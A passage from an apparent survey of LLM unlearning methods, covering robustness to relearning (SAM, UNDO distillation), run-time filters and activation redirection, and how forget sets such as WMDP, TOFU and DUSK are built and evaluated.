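The approximation shows that SAM adds a penalty on large gradients. Suppose two sets of weights have forget losses of 0.10 and 0.12, with gradients of length 20 and 2. Under ordinary training, the first set is better because its loss is lower. With $\rho=0.01$, the SAM losses are 0.30 and 0.14, so the second set is better under SAM. Its gradient is smaller, so a small change in the weights undoes much less of the forgetting.

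Fan, Jia and colleagues added SAM to NPO on Zephyr-7B and compared it with other ways to smooth the loss. Weight averaging takes the mean of the weights from several points in training. A curvature penalty discourages the gradient from changing quickly. Random smoothing replaces the worst-case $\delta$ with Gaussian noise and minimizes the average,

$$L_{\text{RS}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)\big].$$

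The table gives accuracy in percent. The last three columns show WMDP biology scores after relearning on a small part of the forget set, with either more passes through the sample or more data.

| Method | MMLU | Biology before relearning | Small sample, one pass | Small sample, three passes | Three times the data, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 41 | 55 |
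| NPO with weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 57 | 60 |
| NPO with curvature penalty | 43 | 25 | 38 | 48 | 57 |
| NPO with random smoothing | 41 | 26 | 35 | 58 | 59 |

NPO alone returned to roughly the original model's accuracy in the two stronger tests. SAM did best in all three relearning tests, though it lowered MMLU accuracy by 2 points. With three times the data, its relearning score still climbed from 26 to 55 percent. This is expected from the formula, because SAM protects only weights within a distance $\rho$, and longer training can move them farther than that. A much larger $\rho$ doesn't help, because at 0.1, ten times the value used in these tests, the perturbation interfered with the forgetting itself.

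SAM's additional 2-point drop in MMLU is also small compared with the drop from NPO itself, which had already left the score well below the original model's 58 percent. RMU kept it at 57 percent. SAM made RMU more resistant to relearning too, but not as resistant as NPO with SAM. Fan, Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to RMU changing only three layers, while relearning can change all of them.

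SAM also helped NPO's forgetting survive fine-tuning on news articles, school mathematics or film reviews. It helped on both halves of MUSE too, where relearning restored word-for-word recall more readily than general knowledge of the text. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) extends the approach to models that also process images.

The comparison by Fan, Wang and colleagues supports SAM but not LAT. In the same comparison, two other methods also improved resistance: invariant risk minimization, which aims to keep the forgetting stable across different kinds of data, and TAR (tampering attack resistance), which simulates fine-tuning attacks during unlearning. However, TAR markedly worsened the model's performance on tasks that require written answers.

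*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests why forgetting reverses so easily. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. After gradient ascent on the cybersecurity forget set, most of the change in Llama-3.1-8B lay in a few dominant directions, and relearning restored these first. The pattern was the same with only a quarter of the forget set. The paper argues that unlearning should also change the minor directions, and tests a method for this on Gemma and Qwen models with 9 and 8 billion weights, respectively.

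### Noise that protects harmless questions

Random smoothing adds noise to the weights while the model forgets. Dang, Hoang and colleagues add noise to activations on retain-set text for a different purpose, to protect the model's answers to harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set.

They tested this by replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2". Zephyr unlearned with RMU scored 56.8 percent on the ordinary questions and 47.3 percent on the altered ones. Training with noise raised the altered score to 52.3 percent and barely changed the ordinary one, at 56.9 percent, while WMDP accuracy rose slightly, from 28.2 to 29.8 percent. Averaged over three RMU-type methods, the noise recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost when the word was inserted. For six variants of NPO, SimNPO and DPO, it recovered about half.

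Training with noise did not protect against relearning, and models trained with it recovered forgotten knowledge faster than those trained without it. Dang, Hoang and colleagues suggest that smoothing the model's behaviour around retained text also makes later training easier. They base this on an analogy with a theoretical result on simpler models and did not test it directly.

The same experiments give more evidence of suppression. Further training on cybersecurity text alone restored the models' biology scores, and training on biology text restored their cybersecurity scores. Cybersecurity text contains little virology, so the training probably weakened a disruption common to both subjects.

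### Matching the retrained model is not enough

All these defences start from the original weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether forgetting can last when it starts from those weights, even under ideal conditions. They assumed that a developer already has a model retrained without the data to be forgotten and can copy its outputs exactly. They ran one experiment on a language and one on arithmetic, using small models they had trained from scratch on all the data, including what was to be forgotten.

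The language experiment used a model with 100 million weights, built like a small version of Google's Gemma 2. The original model was trained on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean, and the retrained model on the English alone. The goal was to forget Korean, and success was measured by the prediction loss on unseen text in each language.

The arithmetic experiment used a model with 300 million weights. The original model was trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, mixed with English text. The questions included bare equations and word problems, such as sharing cookies among students. The retrained model was trained with extra English text in place of multiplication and division. Here the researchers measured the share of correct answers.

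In each setting, Lee and colleagues then trained two student models to reproduce the retrained model's output probabilities on the retained and forgotten material. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. The KL divergence from the retrained model fell close to zero for both, so the two students' outputs were nearly identical.

When the models were trained further on the forgotten material, the student that started from the original weights regained Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the retrained model learned them. The student that started from random weights was about as slow as the retrained model. Lee and colleagues compared the models at the learning rate that brought the ability back most quickly, and the models ranked in the same order at every other rate they tried.

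This is a serious problem for any test that compares only outputs. A model could match the retrained one perfectly on TOFU's forget quality and still recover the forgotten facts quickly. This is probably because training stops changing the weights once the outputs match, which can happen while most of the model's internal mechanisms for Korean are still in place. A random network starts without these mechanisms and doesn't learn them by matching the retrained model's outputs. However, a language is a much broader target than a fact about one author, and the experiments don't show whether the difference would be as large for a few facts.

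### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who had a retrained model wouldn't need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher instead. They call this procedure Unlearn-and-Distill. They first made a model unlearn Korean with GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt, which flattens the output probabilities. They then trained a student of the same size from random weights to match the unlearned model.

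The MaxEnt teacher's loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 that comes from giving all of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability. The GradDiff teacher's loss rose to 35, far worse than uniform guessing. The loss on English hardly changed for either teacher.

The student trained on the same mixture of English and Korean as the original model. At each position it learned to match the teacher's prediction rather than the actual next token, so on Korean text it learned only the teacher's uninformative predictions. This stage didn't require sorting the text by language. The unlearning step needed labelled examples, but they amounted to less than 0.01 percent of the original training data. Retraining without Korean would require labelling all of that data, which is easy for a language but very hard for hazardous biology scattered across trillions of tokens.

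With every unlearning method and in both settings, the distilled student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the retrained model. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher had unlearned poorly. RMU had cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88 to 62 percent and left 7 percent on multiplication and division, compared with 80 and 1 percent for MaxEnt. A student can't be expected to do better than its teacher on either measure, so distillation makes the forgetting last longer but not more precise.

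UNDIAL and DUET also use distillation, but their students start from the original model's weights, which was the weak starting point in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Zhong and colleagues' prompt test of DUET doesn't involve any further training.

### UNDO: damaging the weights and repairing them

Training a student from random weights took as many updates as training the original model. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

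$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

The unlearned model's weights are $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$, and $N$ contains random values like those used to initialize a new network. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to erase, and $\beta$ scales the noise. The model is unchanged when $\alpha=0$ and completely random when $\alpha=\beta=1$. Distillation then trains the damaged copy (the student) to match the undamaged unlearned model (the teacher). Training stops when the student reaches at least 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the retained material or has gone through the full training data once.

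With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a random value of 0.2 give a new weight of $0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.1\times0.2=0.212$. Almost all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, and the noise adds only 0.012. Consistent with this, changing $\alpha$ in the experiments had a large effect on both robustness and compute, while $\beta$ mattered little except when $\alpha$ was very low.

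To compare settings, Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale where 0 means relearning as quickly as the unlearned teacher and 1 means relearning as slowly as the retrained model. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute used, and even $\alpha=0.2$ gave a noticeable improvement. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of about 0.55 or more. With $\alpha=0.6$, the repair used about 35 percent of the original training data for language and 20 percent for arithmetic.

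At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 percent of the compute that retraining used, and needed labels for 0.01 percent of the data. The compute figure is based on the number of training steps. A distillation step also has to run the teacher, which adds roughly a third to the step's compute unless the developer has stored the teacher's predictions, so the real reduction in compute could be small. The reduction in labels is much larger and doesn't depend on how compute is measured.

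Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO at $\alpha=0.6$ with SAM, UNDIAL and RepNoise, which adds noise to the internal representation of unwanted material. SAM and RepNoise lost much of their effect under extensive relearning. UNDO kept more of its effect than the other three at a similar level of retained performance.

### The test on a real model

UNDO's advantage mostly disappeared on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model in the study and the only one that the researchers hadn't trained themselves. They unlearned biology or cybersecurity with MaxEnt or RMU, then applied UNDO with $\alpha=0.25$ and no noise. UNDO slowed relearning in every combination, but MMLU accuracy was 4.88 percent lower on average. Other methods, including SAM and RepNoise, reached a similar balance between lasting forgetting and retained ability.

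More damage would probably have made the forgetting last longer, but the researchers couldn't repair it. The table shows MMLU accuracy after distillation.

| Share of the weights erased ($\alpha$) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Gemma performed at about chance level with the setting that worked well on the small models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of the 2 trillion that Google had used, and had no access to the original data. Their explanation is plausible, because the small models needed 20 to 35 percent of their training data at the same $\alpha$. If Gemma needed a similar share, distillation would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. Only a company that trains its own models could easily pay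 for that.

Such a company may already be planning to distil, since developers often distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Unlearning the large model first would then add little to the cost. However, the student would have to learn only from the teacher's predictions, because ordinary training on unfiltered text would teach it the hazardous material.

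## Leaving the weights alone: prompts, filters and changes at run time

Repairing a damaged Gemma model by distillation might take hundreds of billions of tokens. A company that sells access to a model without releasing its weights controls all the model's inputs and outputs. It can therefore use much less compute by checking each question or answer and leaving the model unchanged.

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) argues that prompts and filters may be enough for a company that keeps its model's weights private. Users see only the model's outputs, and most benchmarks score only outputs. Unlearning helps privacy only if the weights have stayed private, because nobody can withdraw the data in an earlier version that is already public. Fine-tuning is also brittle, and no one has shown conclusively that it prevents information from resurfacing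 better than a filter does.

Researchers have tested very simple prompts and filters as alternatives to changing the weights. A two-sentence instruction to answer as if it had never known about Harry Potter halved Llama-2-7B's score for familiarity with the books. Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning did better after only 20 steps, but a larger Llama model with the prompt did better still, and GPT-4 with the prompt did best. The instruction also lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 57.7 to 18.9 percent, which is worse than guessing. The extra text probably disrupted the way the model handled the questions.

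On TOFU, a similar instruction didn't change the answers, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the output instead. The table gives percentages for the 10 percent task.

| Filter | Forgotten authors: answers withheld | Retained authors: correct answers let through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92 | 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, asked directly | 93 | 21 |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 97 | 93 |
| Search for the author's name | 92 | 100 |

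A name search did as well as GPT-4, partly because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. Real requests rarely identify their subject so clearly. Still, the fine-tuning methods in the original TOFU experiments struggled to achieve as much forgetting with as little damage.

The filter did worse on WMDP. Answers there are single letters, which give an output filter nothing to judge, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. They asked Llama-2-7B whether each question would suit a general college exam and, if not, told the Zephyr model to answer incorrectly. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell only from 63.7 to 47.5 percent, a loss of about a quarter of the correct answers and a much smaller drop than with RMU. Accuracy on ordinary virology was 48.2 percent, far higher than with RMU, and MMLU accuracy fell about as little as with RMU. But the filter preserved this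 other knowledge partly because it let dangerous questions through.

### Forget examples in the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses this ability to counteract training. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to rate people from their financial records, and Alice, whose rating is "positive", asks the company to delete her data. The company starts each prompt with Alice's record and a randomly chosen different rating, such as "neutral". It then adds other people's records with their correct ratings, followed by the new query.

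The false rating makes the model less confident about Alice's true one. The correct examples are meant to keep the model from overcorrecting, which would lower accuracy on other people and make the model behave differently from a retrained one. The method needs no access to the weights. With Llama-2-7B, it ran on a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, while gradient ascent needed one with 80.

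Pawelczyk and colleagues tested in-context unlearning on classifying text and answering questions, with forget sets of up to 20 examples. They compared the model's losses on those examples with the losses of models that had never trained on them. In-context unlearning did about as well as methods that change the weights, and sometimes better. The researchers offer it as a patch until a company can update its model.

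*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) argues that flipped labels mainly test classification rather than knowledge, and that producing a wrong output isn't forgetting. Later results support this objection. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), Turani, Parraga and colleagues adapted in-context unlearning to TOFU and scored forgetting from 0 to 1, using both answer probabilities and extractable text. In-context unlearning scored 0.00 to 0.09, no better than the original models, while the retrained models scored 0.61 to 0.65.

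The method is also an odd way to honour a deletion request, because the company has to keep Alice's record to put it in every prompt.

### Corrupting the prompts that a detector flags

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ECO, a method that first uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that a prompt concerns the material to be forgotten. If this probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, ECO corrupts the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. Other prompts go through unchanged. The researchers choose $\tau$ on separate examples to keep both misses and false alarms low.

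A fixed refusal would be simpler but unlike a retrained model's answer. Corruption is meant to make the model respond as if it had never learned the subject. ECO changes only the first number in each embedding, by an amount that depends on a strength $\sigma$. Let $d(\sigma)$ be the average gap between the model's test scores and those expected from a retrained model. On a multiple-choice test, for example, the expected score might be that of random guessing. ECO adjusts $\sigma$ by trying a slightly higher and a slightly lower value:

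$$\sigma_{k+1}=\sigma_k-\eta\,\frac{d(\sigma_k+\mu)-d(\sigma_k-\mu)}{2\mu}.$$

If the gap is 0.36 at $\sigma=9$ and 0.30 at $\sigma=11$, the slope is −0.03. With $\eta=50$, the strength then rises from 10 to 11.5. This calculation only requires running the model, so it works at any size. Liu and colleagues applied ECO to 100 models with 0.5 to 236 billion weights and reported almost no side effects, even on closely related subjects.

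Later tests were less favourable and gave conflicting results. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, Turani and colleagues measured a forgetting score of only 0.08 for ECO. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, measured 0.69 with a model of the same size and a larger forget set, perhaps because they used stronger corruption. Turani and colleagues also found that ECO cut the utility of a 1-billion-weight model from 0.60 to 0.42 on the 5 percent task. ECO doesn't change prompts it hasn't flagged, so the loss must have come from prompts it flagged by mistake.

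*GUARD* (2025) also relies on detection but restricts the answer while the model generates it. In Merchant and Levy's comparison, it scored 0.01 for forgetting, the same as the original model.

### Correcting the logits with two small models

Divergence Decoding, Merchant and Levy's own method, needs no detector. It tries to estimate the logits that the large model would have produced after retraining. To do this, the researchers train two small models, one on all the data and one on the retained data alone. The difference between the two shows how leaving out the forget set changes a model's predictions. They add that difference to the large model's logits:

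$$\hat z(v)=z_{\text{large}}(v)+\alpha\,\big[z_{\text{retain}}(v)-z_{\text{all}}(v)\big],$$

where $v$ is a possible next token and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the large model's probability by the ratio of the small models' probabilities, raised to the power $\alpha$, and rescales the result. A token that both small models find equally likely gets no correction, so ordinary grammar should survive.

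Here is a made-up example with three possible tokens for Carmen Montenegro's genre and $\alpha=1.5$.

| Token | Large model | Small model, all data | Small model, retained data | Correction | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| historical | 7 | 5 | 2 | −4.5 | 2.5 | 98% | 20% |
| romance | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | +0.75 | 3.75 | 2% | 68% |
| crime | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 1% | 12% |

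With $\alpha=1$, "historical" would still be the most likely word, at 57 percent, because the large model has memorized the fact more firmly than the small one. This may be why the best $\alpha$ on TOFU was about 1.5 when the small models had 1 billion weights and 1.2 when they had 3 billion.

A second version rules out the $k$ tokens that diverge most at each step. The next table gives results for both versions on the 10 percent task of TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B. The privacy score measures how hard it is to tell that the model was trained on the forget set, and the utility score also penalizes incoherent answers about forgotten authors. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

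| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, $\alpha=1.5$ | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, $k=20$ | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| ECO | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The version with $k=20$ gets a higher combined score than the retrained model, but only because the score rewards a model for forgetting more than the retrained model does. The version with $\alpha=1.5$ is more impressive because it nearly matches the retrained model on all three measures.

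TOFU is close to an ideal case, though. A developer can easily fine-tune a small model on everything except the forgotten authors, but for knowledge from general training there is no such clean pair of models with and without it. On MUSE, Divergence Decoding was only marginally better than the best alternatives at blocking answers to questions about the text, and worse than some at preventing word-for-word recall. The small models should also come from the same family as the large one, because with small models from other families, the combined score on TOFU fell to between 0.44 and 0.59, below NPO's.

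Each token now requires running three models. If the large model has $N$ weights and each small one $n$, computation rises by about $2n/N$, or 20 percent for a 10-billion-weight model with two 1-billion-weight helpers. Running the models in parallel usually adds less than 0.5 percent to the response time. A provider can also distill the corrected predictions into the large model, an approach that scored 0.73 on the combined measure. For an 8-billion-weight model, 1-billion-weight helpers and ten passes through a forget set of 1 million tokens, Merchant and Levy's formula gives distillation a lower total computation than running the helpers after about 130 million tokens of use.

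A busy chatbot would reach that point quickly, but a bank testing a trading strategy on past data might not. The bank might want a model to forget the 2008 financial crisis so that it judges the market using only information available at the time. If the model forgot too much, it would rate a recession as less likely than people did at the time, which would spoil the test.

### Turning activations away from the forgotten subject

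GUARD-IT, a method by Turani and colleagues (different from GUARD), changes the model's activations only while it answers a flagged question, whereas RMU permanently changes the activations that hazardous text produces. GUARD-IT first uses a small text encoder to group the forget documents by topic. It then records the model's average activation for each group, and for the retain set as a whole, at a layer about a quarter of the way through the network. These steps involve no training and took between 1 and 11 minutes on one graphics card.

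When a question arrives, a gate compares it with the centre of each group. If no cosine similarity reaches 0.55, the model runs as usual. Otherwise the method averages the activations of the matching groups into a vector $f$ and removes the part that $f$ shares with the retain-set average $r$:

$$v=f-\frac{f\cdot r}{r\cdot r}\,r.$$

It rescales $v$ to a typical activation length, giving $\hat v$, and turns the current activation $h$ away from it:

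$$h'=\|h\|\,\frac{h-\alpha\hat v}{\|h-\alpha\hat v\|}.$$

In two dimensions, let $r=(2,\,0)$ and $f=(3,\,4)$, so that $v=(0,\,4)$. Scaling $v$ to a typical length of 5 gives $\hat v=(0,\,5)$. With $\alpha=0.2$, an activation of $(3,\,4)$ becomes $(3,\,3)$, which the method rescales to length 5, giving about $(3.5,\,3.5)$. Later layers therefore receive an activation of the usual length, unlike with RMU.

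On Zephyr-7B, redirection cut accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10 to 26.47 percent, close to random guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90 to 58.05 percent. Both results are slightly better than RMU's, which is strong for a method that requires no training. On TOFU's 1 percent task, redirection scored 0.77 and 0.92 for forget quality on two Llama models, above the passing threshold of 0.05. On the 5 percent task it failed, scoring 0.001 and 0.004.

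Turani and colleagues also kept the gate but replaced the redirection with an instruction to refuse. The forgetting score on the 1 percent task dropped from 0.68 to 0.13, which they take as evidence that redirection does more than a guardrail. The comparison understates what guardrails can do, because the model mostly did not follow the instruction, and its answers still had a word overlap of 0.80 with those it was meant to forget. A provider could have sent a fixed refusal instead. Redirection still left an overlap of 0.50, and in one case the 8-billion-weight model correctly named the jobs of a supposedly forgotten author's parents.

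### Where run-time control is enough

A method with a detector can't be more reliable than the detector. In Turani and colleagues' tests, the gate responded to 86 percent of questions about forgotten authors, and to 74 percent when the questions included wording designed to get around safeguards. The original model answered the rest with all its knowledge intact. The gate also responded to 1 percent of unrelated questions. Even a much lower false-alarm rate could matter in a public service. If one question in 10,000 concerns the forgotten material, a rate of 0.1 percent affects about ten harmless questions for each relevant one.

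For a hosted chatbot that must stop reciting a novel, these errors are probably tolerable, and a filter can be in place within hours. Xu and colleagues point out that information deleted from the weights can survive in the documents, caches and stored memories that a modern system consults. An output filter can catch text from any of these sources. For hazardous knowledge, a filter is useful as one layer of protection, but a determined user can get around it by finding questions that it misses.

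The provider should also be careful about revealing token probabilities. Before redirection, membership inference tests separated forgotten text from unseen text almost perfectly, with a score of 1.00 where chance is 0.5. Afterwards most tests scored about 0.25, but anyone who knows about the defence can reverse them and score about 0.75.

None of these methods protects released weights, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. For released models, Turani and colleagues therefore describe their method as a complement to changing the weights. Thaker and colleagues are right that unlearning comes too late for weights that are already public, but a developer can still change the weights before a first release. Further training may undo the change, but a filter on the developer's own servers would not protect the released weights at all.

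It is unsettled whether run-time control satisfies a legal duty to erase data. Thaker and colleagues note that neither fine-tuning nor filtering has definitively met the legal requirements, and that future rules might require changes to the weights. Run-time methods also keep something derived from the data they are supposed to erase. A name filter stores the name, one of the small models in Divergence Decoding is trained on the forget set, and Turani and colleagues warn that the activations their method stores need their own protection. A regulator concerned only with what the public can extract might accept this, but one concerned with whether the company still holds the data probably wouldn't.

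## What exactly should be forgotten

Suppose a chemist named Tove Brekke objects to a magazine profile in a model's training data. The profile gives Brekke's birthplace as Bergen and describes research on a class of very toxic compounds. An encyclopedia entry in the training data gives the same birthplace. The developer could try to remove the profile, the birthplace, everything about Brekke or, for safety reasons, the ability to make the compounds.

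| Target | Forget set | Retain set | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record | The profile | All other training text, including the encyclopedia | The model behaves like one retrained without the profile |
| The fact | The birthplace in many wordings | Brekke's other facts, other chemists' birthplaces | No wording of the question brings out "Bergen" |
| The person | All text about Brekke | Other chemists, general chemistry | The model can't answer questions about Brekke |
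| The capability | Papers on the compounds, whoever wrote them | Harmless chemistry, Brekke's biography | Accuracy on questions about the compounds falls to guessing |

A model that answers "Bergen" can pass the first test, because the encyclopedia still contains that answer, but it fails the second. Deleting the profile also does little to remove information about the compounds, since the model probably learned that chemistry from papers that never mention Brekke. Xu and colleagues point out that even a single fact may come from records that nobody can identify.

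### How far a fact extends

*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates instance-level forgetting, which removes particular statements, from domain-level forgetting, which removes a whole subject. For both, it defines a real forget set, which contains the matching texts in the training data, and an ideal one, which adds every other text with the same information. If the fact to be forgotten is that Brekke comes from Bergen, the ideal set would include that sentence and every statement that implies it, even those nobody has written. This set is infinite, so developers always work from a sample.

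A model may also be able to rebuild a fact from others. If it knows which hospital Brekke was born in and that the hospital is in Bergen, it can infer that Brekke was born in Bergen. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) measures how far unlearning lowers the model's confidence in such chains. Because a chain needs every fact in it, its confidence is that of its weakest fact, so two facts with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.4. Erasing the hospital's location would break the chain, but it would also remove a fact that many other people may need. A second score therefore measures whether the model still knows 30 nearby facts that belong to none of the chains.

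*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines the target more narrowly, as the model's next-token probabilities at the point where the answer begins. Ideally, unlearning would make these match the retrained model's. In "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie", that point is just before "Carrie", the only word that carries the fact. This definition leaves ordinary grammar out of the target, but it covers only one question at a time and does not address the chains.

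### How developers build forget sets

The forget set for a single record can be the document itself, as in MUSE. For a person, it is usually a list of questions and answers, as in TOFU. Defining the set for a whole subject requires more judgment. In WMDP, experts first defined the threat, then chose subfields and databases and selected the relevant papers.

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, instead of experts to produce the text for the forget set. Given only a word such as "biosecurity", the model lists 10 subfields. For each subfield, it writes 20 points for each of four kinds of reader, from schoolchildren to PhD students. It then turns each of the 800 points into five textbook chapters, and the 20,000 longest sentences from these chapters make up the forget set.

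The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning with this set and three others. The filtered set contains passages that GPT-4o-mini picked from public training text, and the last set contains key facts that GPT-4o-mini listed in response to a simple request. Each result is an average over the three best settings.

| Forget set | RMU, Mistral-7B | RMU, Llama-3-8B | Rerouting, Llama-3-8B |
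|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Expert selection | 30.9 | 27.8 | 29.2 |
| Textbook | 30.9 | 49.2 | 37.7 |
| Filtered text | 31.7 | 56.7 | 26.8 |
| Listed facts | 45.7 | 71.2 | 67.2 |

With RMU on Llama, the choice of forget set determined whether the model forgot almost all of the target knowledge or none of it. A poor set can also damage unrelated abilities. When Zhu and colleagues used a cybersecurity set that other researchers had scraped from the web, RMU cut Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 50.2 to 4.5 percent. With the expert set, accuracy fell only to 48.2 percent.

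BiForget, the method from *From Domains to Instances*, generates the forget set with the same model that will undergo unlearning, so that the text reflects what that model knows. When the target is a subject, the model lists relevant topics and writes about each in several formats until new text adds little variety. A second stage searches for knowledge that ordinary questions miss. When the target is a single fact, the model writes paraphrases of it.

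On Llama-3-8B with RMU, BiForget cut biology accuracy to 26.5 percent, compared with 28.4 for the expert set, and kept MMLU at 62.7 percent, compared with 59.1. It did worse on cybersecurity, where accuracy fell only to 28.6 percent, compared with 26.3 for the expert set. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of the field, which makes the forget data it generates worse. For the textbook set, they measured 33.0 percent on biology, while Zhu and colleagues measured 49.2 with the same model and method, so tuning can matter about as much as the choice between two good forget sets.

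### Small subsets that do the work of the whole

Most of the text seems unnecessary, even in the expert set. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, ran RMU on Zephyr-7B with a random 5 percent of WMDP's biology set. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to 28.0 percent, compared with 30.5 percent when they used the full set, and the two MMLU scores were within a point of each other. NPO gave a similar result, as did tests on MUSE. More careful ways of choosing the 5 percent rarely beat random selection by more than the random samples differed among themselves.

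The small sets need more training passes. With 1 percent of the data, RMU took more than 70 passes to match one pass through the full set. Seventy passes through 1 percent of the data equal 0.7 of a full pass, so the small set saves data but little computation.

Pal and colleagues tested what the small sets contribute by having a language model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity, then training on those words without the surrounding sentences. This produced most of the forgetting. So the forget set acts more like a pointer to a subject than a list of facts. An update meant to remove Brekke's birthplace would then also affect facts nobody asked to remove. Forgetting from small sets may also be less lasting, since models unlearned on them sometimes recovered faster during later fine-tuning on unrelated data.

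### Facts that several documents share

*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) directly tests the conflict between Brekke's profile and the encyclopedia. It describes 120 invented professors in five documents, each in a different style, such as an interview or a career timeline. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more of its own. A model that unlearns one document should lose the 12 professors found only there and keep the 60 who also appear in the others.

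The table gives word overlap with the correct answers for Llama-3-8B, for some of the nine methods tested.

| Model | Only in the forgotten document (lower is better) | Shared by all documents | Only in the other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
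| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |

Jeung and colleagues stopped each method once its score in the last column fell below 70, so every method shows some damage there by design. The other two columns are more informative. No method came near the retrained model on either, although most had largely stopped the model from reciting the document. The forget loss treats the shared professors as unwanted because they appear in the forgotten document, and a retain loss didn't reliably correct this. Adding ordinary training on the retained documents raised gradient ascent's score on shared facts to 63.7, but the model then kept more of what it should have forgotten (38.2).

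### How the model learned a fact, and whether it did

In DUSK, TOFU and MUSE, the model learns the facts through fine-tuning shortly before it has to forget them. *PULSE* (2025) objects that real requests may concern knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of knowledge in models that process images and text. The pretrained knowledge was about real faces and landmarks, and the fine-tuned knowledge was about invented ones. With NPO at identical settings, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly.

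Chew and colleagues also prove that forgetting pretrained knowledge always means losing some other knowledge, under assumptions about how the two depend on the weights. The minimum loss grows faster than linearly with the amount forgotten. For fine-tuned knowledge the loss can be zero, because the developer can go back to the model before fine-tuning. This second result has limited use, since on TOFU going back would also delete what the model learned about the 180 or more authors it is supposed to keep.

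How often a fact appears in the training data also affects how hard it is to unlearn. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on fake biographies and found that biographies repeated more often were harder to unlearn. The pattern was similar for real facts in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. Facts that a benchmark adds once, late in training, are therefore probably easier to unlearn than facts about a famous person.

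A person who makes a request also can't see what the model has learned. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a model ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors, then ran gradient ascent on only five of the ten. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.995 to 0.312 for the targeted facts, but only to 0.624 for the omitted facts about the same authors. For unrelated authors it was 0.658, so gradient ascent on some facts about a person had almost no specific effect on the rest.

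In the second experiment, the request also included five facts per author that the model had never learned. The requested answers ended at about the same probability as before, but the probability of answers about unrelated authors fell to 0.412. Gradient ascent makes large updates for answers that are already improbable, and when there is nothing specific to erase, those updates damage general knowledge. Word overlap for unrelated authors fell only from 0.640 to 0.609, so the extra damage affected the probabilities much more than the text.

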